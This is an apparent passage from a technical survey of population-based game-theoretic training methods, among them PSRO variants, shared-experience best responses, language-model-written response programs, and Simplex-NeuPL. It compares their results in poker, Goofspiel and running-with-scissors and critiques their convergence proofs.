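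Mixed-Opponents can introduce a useful opponent that the population lacks, but training no longer targets the solver's mixture. Even an exact response to the new opponent might score nothing against the Nash mixture, so double oracle's convergence proof no longer applies. In a three-player version of Gathering, Mixed-Opponents found a solution about as good as PSRO's in half the training time.

### Training every player from the same games

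When players have separate populations, PSRO normally trains a response for each player. In poker and Stratego, McAleer and colleagues instead trained one policy that takes the side it is playing as an input. They found this more efficient than training two populations, especially in larger games.

*Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) keeps the populations separate but trains every player's response on the same games. In each iteration, the players play their current mixtures against one another, and the program records everyone's actions and rewards for training. With $n$ players and $B$ episodes per response, this reduces the training data for an iteration from $nB$ episodes to $B$. The program still has to fill the payoff table.

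The records show only what the current policies do, but a best response may need to do something else. Suppose both players' populations contain only rock and paper, and the Nash mixture plays only paper. Every recorded game is then paper against paper. Scissors would win every time, but it never appears in the records, so the learner has no evidence that it wins.

Actions that appear only a few times in the records can mislead the learner in the opposite direction. Suppose an action wins one point 40% of the time and loses one otherwise, for an average of −0.2. If it appears three times, there is a 35% chance that it wins at least twice and so looks profitable. Among ten such actions, at least one looks profitable about 99% of the time. A learner that trains only on the records can't discover the mistake by trying the action again, as it would if it could play new games.

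Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek test three remedies. The *conservative* version copies the current mixture's behaviour wherever an action appears fewer times than some threshold. Apart from estimation error, the response is no worse than the mixture. But in the rock-paper-scissors example it would keep playing paper and score zero, so the loop would look finished.

In the *exploratory* version, while the program collects data, each player deviates from its mixture with probability $\delta$ at each decision. The player can deviate by choosing an action at random. With $\delta=0.1$ and 10,000 games of rock-paper-scissors, this would make each player choose scissors about 333 times. In *targeted* exploration, the player instead follows the response it is currently training, which collects more data on the actions that look promising.

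Exploration also changes the opponents. With targeted exploration at $\delta=0.5$, the setting used in the main experiments, half of the opponent's decisions come from a response that is still being trained instead of from the solver's mixture. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek think this gives each learner a preview of its opponent's next policy, which could explain why training improved faster than under PSRO in the early iterations.

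The *hybrid* version uses shared data in most iterations and ordinary separate training in every tenth or thirtieth iteration. The table compares the methods' lowest NashConv (the sum of the players' gains from deviating) in Leduc poker after 100 iterations.

| Method | Training episodes | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO with separate training | 2 million | Lowest |
| Shared data, no remedy | 1 million | Clearly higher, after progress stalled |
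| Conservative | 1 million | Better than no remedy, but far from PSRO |
| Random exploration, $\delta=0.1$ | 1 million | Moderately better than no remedy |
| Targeted exploration, $\delta=0.5$ | 1 million | Close to PSRO |
| Targeted, with separate training every tenth iteration | 1.1 million | About the same as PSRO |

The conservative version did poorly even though the experimenters gave it an unrealistic advantage by trying thresholds from 0 to 50 in each iteration and keeping the best one. Random exploration was sensitive to the choice of $\delta$ and did worse than no remedy when $\delta$ exceeded 0.4.

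In small, thoroughly explored Kuhn poker, sharing data worked well without any remedy. In three simulated environments with continuous movement, targeted exploration again came close to PSRO, although the error there was only estimated using trained attackers. Some of these environments had more than two agents, but the experiments grouped them into two teams, so the saving was never more than half. Sharing should help most in games with many separate players, but this remains untested.

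The theoretical guarantee for exploration is weak. If each response comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best score against the perturbed opponents, the theorem says that no player can gain more than

$$\varepsilon+2R\delta$$

by deviating from the final mixture, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At $\delta=0.5$ this is at least $R$, so it rules nothing out. At $\delta=0.1$ it still allows a gain of 5.2 chips in Leduc poker, where a player can win or lose at most 13.

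The proof also treats $\delta$ as the probability of deviating at least once in a game, but the method deviates with probability $\delta$ at every decision. If an opponent makes $T$ decisions, the probability of at least one deviation can be as high as $1-(1-\delta)^T$, and the bound should use this value instead of $\delta$. For ten decisions and $\delta=0.1$, this value is about 65%.

### Having a language model write the response

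*Code-Space Response Oracles* uses Python programs written by a language model as responses, instead of neural networks. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code of the opponents in the current mixture or a summary of how they play. The simplest version accepts the first program. Another tests the program against the mixture and has the model revise it up to ten times if it loses. A third uses AlphaEvolve to search for a good program.

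This replaces the training games with calls to the model and a smaller number of test games. The resulting code is readable but isn't guaranteed to be close to a best response.

The experiments ran for 20 iterations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. One game was rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times, in which a player can look for patterns in the opponent's moves. The final mixtures were tested against 43 hand-written programs, most of them from past competitions.

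| Method | Average score per match | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Code written in one attempt, from summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Code revised up to ten times, from source code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Code evolved with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 |
| A 27-billion-parameter language model choosing every move | 193.2 | 67.2 |

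The large advantage over PSRO is mainly due to the baseline's poor results, since a player who moved at random would average about zero. Regret minimisation, which learned by self-play without a language model, beat all three code-writing versions in the table on both measures.

The choice of opponents still mattered. When the prompt contained no information about the opponents, the average score was 135.3 but the worst loss rose to 614.2. Showing the model the five highest-weighted opponents generally worked better than showing it every opponent above a minimum weight.

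The other game was Leduc poker over 100 hands. The AlphaEvolve version averaged 49.3 against three opponents: a near-equilibrium strategy, one that always calls, and one that folds whenever it can. The near-equilibrium strategy averaged 39.8, and PSRO with reinforcement learning averaged 13.3. The AlphaEvolve version beat the near-equilibrium strategy's average mainly because it won far more from the opponent that always calls.

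It lost only 4.4 per match to the near-equilibrium strategy, but that doesn't show low exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium player.

If the program revises its code at most ten times per iteration, 20 iterations need no more than 220 attempts at writing a policy, while a language model that chooses every move needs 1,000 calls for a single match. The method depends on how well the model writes code and how much opponent code fits in a prompt. It is unclear whether it would work in Stratego or StarCraft, where describing the state of the game takes a lot of text.

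*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* applies the same loop to optimisation problems. One player is a program that solves problems, and the other generates them. The generator's payoff is the percentage by which the solver's answers fall short of a reference solution. In each of eight iterations, a language model evolves a new solver against the current mixture of generators and a new generator against the current mixture of solvers. The baseline, Evolution of Heuristics, uses the same kind of search but trains its solvers on one fixed distribution of problems.

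| Test problems | Gap with fixed training problems | Gap with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Packing items into bins, hard set, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Packing items into bins, similar to the baseline's training problems | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Shortest tour of more than 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Delivery routes, a varied set of benchmarks | 25.71% | 13.65% |

The loop needs more computation per run, but it also did better than the other method when both had the same running time. In a separate test on tour problems, keeping only the newest solver and generator improved on fixed training but did worse than keeping whole populations.

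The payoff table can be inaccurate here because the best possible answer to a problem is often unknown. For the delivery problems, the reference is the best answer found within a time limit. A poor reference answer makes the solver's gap look smaller, so the generator seems easier than it is. Some packing problems instead use a lower bound on the number of bins, and a bound that is too low makes the gap look larger and the generator seem harder. Both errors affect the Nash mixture, so the next solver may train against the wrong problems.

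## Training one network to respond to every mixture

A PSRO run produces best responses only to the mixtures its solver picked, so someone who later learns exactly which mixture an opponent will use may still have no good response to it.

For example, suppose the population in the earlier two-round game of rock-paper-scissors contains "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", and an opponent announces that it will toss a coin to choose between the first two. The population has no policy that adapts after the first round, so its best reply is "always paper", which averages 1 point. An adaptive policy could average 1.5. The Nash mixture averages zero. *Simplex NeuPL* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022), a set of conference slides, gives a similar example in which a population of three can play the mixture (0, 0.5, 0.5), but finding the best response to it takes more training.

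The Nash mixture is the safe choice, but Liu and colleagues point out that real opponents, including people, often play far from equilibrium. They want a player to have the best response to any belief about the opponent, even that every policy is equally likely. They call this *any-mixture optimality*, and their method, Simplex-NeuPL, aims to achieve it for every mixture of a population with a single network.

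### One network for a whole population

Simplex-NeuPL extends neural population learning (NeuPL), which Liu, Marris and colleagues introduced in *NeuPL* (2022). A NeuPL network takes as input what the player has seen so far and a mixture of the population, then chooses an action meant to beat that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it should play paper when the mixture is all rock.

Each policy in the population is the same network with a different mixture as input. The solver supplies the mixtures. With the Nash solver, the first policy is fixed, the second responds to the first, the third responds to the Nash mixture of the first two, and so on up to a maximum number of policies. For each training game, the program picks a policy and draws an opponent from that policy's mixture. The same network plays both sides. From time to time, the program estimates the payoff table again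 and the solver recalculates the mixtures.

All the policies train at once, so nobody has to decide when one is finished. Suppose the first policy plays rock and the second hasn't yet learned to beat it. The Nash mixture of the two is still all rock, so the network receives the same input for the third policy as for the second, and the two policies are identical. Once the second policy learns to play paper, the Nash mixture becomes all paper, and the third policy trains against that instead. In running-with-scissors, the number of distinct policies levelled off at about 12, even when more were allowed. Liu and colleagues suspect that further exploiters were too hard to find, so the levelling off doesn't show that the population had reached an equilibrium.

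Another network predicts the payoff table, which avoids a separate round of simulation. In exchange, 30% of the training games pair policies at random so that the predictor sees every pairing.

The mixture enters the network only near its output, so all the policies share the layers that process and store the player's observations. To test whether this sharing helps, Liu and colleagues trained new learners against fixed Nash mixtures of the first two, four or seven policies from a running-with-scissors run. Learners that started from random weights beat the mixture of two but not the stronger mixtures, even after long training. Learners that inherited the shared layers beat all three. In ordinary PSRO, the randomly initialized learners' failure to beat the stronger mixtures would have looked like convergence.

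A NeuPL population of eight policies also beat eight-policy populations from four versions of PSRO, including versions with twice as many network updates. Each side played its best mixture against the other. As in the earlier comparisons between populations, winning doesn't establish low exploitability.

### A gap in the convergence proof

Liu and colleagues prove that NeuPL with the Nash solver reaches an equilibrium if it has enough policies and every best response is unique, exact and found in finite time. When several responses tie, they suggest choosing the most random one to make the best response unique.

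A later paper by some of the same researchers shows that this isn't enough. In the counterexample from Liu and colleagues, player 1 publicly picks left, middle or right, and player 2 wins by picking a different direction. If player 1 always picks left, training determines only how player 2 responds to left, because player 2 never faces middle or right. Player 2's responses to those two picks can still change as the shared network changes, so later policies for player 1 may train forever against an opponent that keeps changing.

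The problem disappears if every situation has some chance of arising in training. Running-with-scissors probably meets this condition, but Goofspiel may not, because its best responses are often deterministic. NeuPL-JPSRO, which extends the method to more players, avoids the problem by freezing earlier policies.

### Sampling the rest of the simplex

Simplex-NeuPL changes how the program picks a mixture to train against. It starts with a network, an initial list of mixtures and a solver, then repeats these steps:

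1. With probability $\varepsilon$, the program draws a random mixture of the distinct policies in the current population. Otherwise, it picks one of the solver's distinct mixtures, with equal probability.
2. It draws opponents from that mixture and trains the network to score better against them when given the mixture as input.
3. It updates the payoff table, and the solver recalculates its list.

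Liu and colleagues draw the random mixtures from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to generate probabilities that add up to one. They use the version that makes every point of the population simplex equally likely.

The solver still determines which policies form the corners of the simplex. The network's responses to random mixtures don't join the population, and later policies don't train against them. In the earlier game with policies A to E, a Simplex-NeuPL network could learn both D and E, but with the Nash solver only D would become the next corner, while Global PSRO could add either.

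### Why the network should act like a Bayesian

During training, the network gets the mixture of opponents as input but isn't told which opponent it is facing. To get the highest average score, it has to act as if it updated the mixture's weights by Bayes' rule after each observation, although nothing in the program applies the rule directly.

Suppose a mixture contains a cautious policy with probability 80% and a bold one with probability 20%. The opponent opens with a move that the cautious policy makes 10% of the time and the bold one 60% of the time. The probability that the opponent is bold is now

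$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1}=0.6.$$

If one plan beats the cautious policy and another beats the bold one by the same margin, the player should start with the first plan and switch after this move. If the initial weights were 95% cautious and 5% bold, the same move would raise the probability of a bold opponent to only 24%, and the player should not switch. The right action depends on both the mixture and the game so far, so the network needs both as inputs.

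Liu and colleagues call the policy *informed* when its input is the opponent's true mixture, and *uninformed* when its input gives every policy equal weight. In this example, after the first move, the uninformed player would estimate an 86% chance that the opponent is bold, compared with the correct 60%. If the second move is equally revealing, the figures become 97% and 90%. The uninformed player's estimate gradually approaches the correct one if the game lasts long enough.

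A wrong belief can do more harm than no information. If the input assigns an opponent zero weight, Bayes' rule keeps that weight at zero whatever the opponent does.

### Comparing the network with exact best responses

Five-card Goofspiel is small enough for a program to compute the exact best response to any mixture. The players bid for five prizes, from the most valuable to the least, and can use each bidding card once. They see who won each prize but not which card the opponent played.

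Liu and colleagues trained a population of up to eight policies and tested the network against 25 random mixtures at each of six levels of entropy, a measure of how evenly a mixture spreads its weight. (The paper's appendix instead describes 256 mixtures and seven levels.) The informed policy scored close to the exact best response at every level. The uninformed policy did much worse, although the gap narrowed as the mixtures became more even. The Nash mixture scored about the same as the uninformed policy.

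The network did well on mixtures much less even than most of the random ones it trained on, which is encouraging. According to the appendix's figures, the mixtures' average entropy ranged from 0.46 to 2.03, out of a maximum of 2.08 for eight policies. A uniform draw from the simplex has an average entropy of about 1.72.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues trained an additional network to identify the opponent from the main network's internal record of the game. It trained alongside the main network but could not influence it. They also computed the exact probability of each opponent by considering all 120 orders in which the opponent might have played its five cards, and the additional network's predictions followed these probabilities closely. The main network's near-optimal scores suggest that it uses this information, though the predictions alone don't prove it.

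### What to play when the mixture is unknown

Running-with-scissors gives a player much more time to study the opponent. A game can last 500 steps, and a player can watch which objects disappear before deciding what to collect. Liu and colleagues trained eight policies for this game and compared four ways of playing against random mixtures of them:

- drawing one of the eight policies from the Nash mixture and keeping to it;
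- drawing one of the eight with equal probability and keeping to it;
- using the informed policy;
- using the uninformed policy.

The two adaptive policies did much better than the two that committed to a random draw. The Nash mixture still made a profit on average and beat the even draw. The uninformed policy did surprisingly well, although in Goofspiel it had been no better than the Nash mixture. No exact best response was available, so the comparison doesn't measure how far the informed policy was from optimal play.

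Rock-paper-scissors shows why the length of the game matters. The table gives average scores against an opponent who tosses a coin to choose between "always rock" and "always paper". The uninformed player chooses the first move at random, since all three moves are equally good against an even mixture of the three policies.

| Way of playing | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nash mixture | 0 | 0 |
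| Uninformed policy | 0 | 1 |
| Informed policy | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In one round, the uninformed player has no chance to use what it learns. In two rounds, it always wins the second.

Adapting also creates a weakness. An opponent from outside the population could play rock first and scissors second. The uninformed policy would mistake it for "always rock", reply with paper and lose the second round. The Nash mixture would average zero against this opponent, but it loses a point on average to the uninformed policy.

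Liu and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour in NeuPL's running-with-scissors population. The first three policies each specialised in one object. The fourth watched its opponent before choosing, which let it beat the mixture of the first three. The fifth learned to deceive the fourth.

A player therefore has three reasonable options at test time. The informed policy suits a player with good evidence about the opponent's mixture. The uninformed policy suits a long game against an opponent who probably plays like some member of the population. If the opponent may be trying to exploit the player, the Nash mixture is safer, but only to the extent that the population represents the full game well.

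### Opponents from a separate population

In practice, an opponent's policies usually come from outside the training population, so Liu and colleagues independently trained a second running-with-scissors population from the same initial policy. Both runs discovered the strategies that collect mainly rock, paper or scissors, so their first few policies were fairly similar. Their later policies differed more.

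When the uninformed policy faced these new opponents, the additional network tended to match them with similar policies from its own population. The matches improved early in the game but became less reliable later. By then most games had ended because one player had tagged the other, so the later results come from a few, possibly unusual games.

Liu and colleagues also used the held-out population to test how much random sampling is useful. They varied $\varepsilon$, ran each setting three times and scored the uninformed policy against an even mixture of eight held-out opponents. The policy generalised poorly when trained without random mixtures, and training only on random mixtures was also much worse than combining them with non-random ones. Some random sampling also improved the population's performance when each side played its Nash mixture. Games against random mixtures replace other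 training games, so the total number of games stays the same.

Random sampling alone may have done poorly because uniform draws from the simplex rarely resemble the solver's mixtures, which often put nearly all the weight on one policy. With eight policies, the chance that a uniform draw gives a particular policy at least 90% of the weight is $0.1^7$, or one in ten million. The network would almost never be trained on the responses that are supposed to form new corners of the simplex. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that too few games went towards the solver's targets.

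### Learning from earlier games

A Simplex-NeuPL network learns about its opponent within a single game. A hand of poker is too short to reveal much about an opponent, but players often meet for many hands. Two systems from 2026 use the record of those hands, although they train on collections of opponents instead of every mixture of a population.

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, trained one network on 50 opponents that they made by distorting equilibrium play in Leduc poker. The network learned to imitate the exact best response to each opponent, with some equilibrium play blended in for opponents that were hard to exploit. Against 12 held-out opponents, it won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium strategy did on average. (A big blind is a standard unit of betting.)

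Most of that average comes from a gain of 0.821 against one very weak opponent. The average gain against the other 11 was only 0.041. Trying to exploit an opponent who makes few mistakes can lose more than it gains. The network did clearly worse than equilibrium play against two of the less exploitable opponents, and it lost slightly more to an equilibrium player than another equilibrium player would have.

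*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a network that reads the complete record of earlier hands, using its own past versions and a set of hand-written weak players as opponents. In Leduc poker, the network won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the weak players it had trained against and 1.16 from new ones. When the researchers hid the earlier hands, it won only 0.54 and 0.52, so about half of its winnings depended on remembering the opponent. The new players were variations on familiar styles, so this was a fairly mild test of generalisation.

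AlphaExploitem also scored close to equilibrium level against an equilibrium player, but this doesn't show that its exploitability is low. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not cover opponents who adapt, and that writing weak opponents by hand may be hard to scale to a game as complex as Texas Hold'em.

Another approach is to model the opponent's behaviour directly. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) considers a fixed opponent drawn from a known distribution and shows that earlier methods may never identify its true strategy, however many games they observe. The paper's algorithm looks for the most probable strategy, using a prior over what the opponent might do at each decision. This prior can cover behaviour that no existing policy shows, whereas Simplex-NeuPL's input can only assign weights to policies in its population. All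 the opponent models tested won significantly more from their target than the best Nash equilibrium did.

Other recent work changes how one model represents many policies. *Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (2025) uses a network that generates the weights of other networks from points in a continuous space. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) samples new policies from the internal space of a NeuPL variant. Generating a new policy this way differs from finding the best response to a given mixture.

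### How much of the bottleneck remains

Simplex-NeuPL greatly reduces the time needed to have some response ready for every mixture. Its runs took one to three days, compared with the 2.2 years estimated earlier for a grid of eight-policy mixtures. The method can also extend to games with more players. In the two-player cheetah task, Liu and colleagues found that an uninformed back-leg policy could test its partner's ability, then either cooperate or take over.

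Training one network saves computation by sharing what it learns across mixtures, so the quality of any particular response is uncertain. Where the best response changes from one policy to another, the network may blur the boundary. This barely lowers the score near the boundary, because the two policies score almost the same there. Small regions are a bigger problem. If a response is one point better than the alternatives but only in a thousandth of the simplex, missing it lowers the average score by only 0.001. Training would therefore do little to correct the error, and a test on a few hundred random mixtures would probably not sample that region.

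A network with a small average error can still have large errors on some mixtures. If it falls short of the best response by 0.02 on average across the simplex, it could fall short by 0.2 on as many as a tenth of all mixtures. The average also doesn't measure how well the network responds to opponents outside the population.

Responding well to every mixture also doesn't remove the limits on how a population grows. In the bigger-number game, even a network with perfect responses would still have to move up one number at a time.

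In a small game, researchers can check the network's response to an important mixture by computing the exact best response. In a large game, the practical check is to train a separate policy against that mixture and compare its score with the network's, but this requires the training run that the shared network was meant to avoid.
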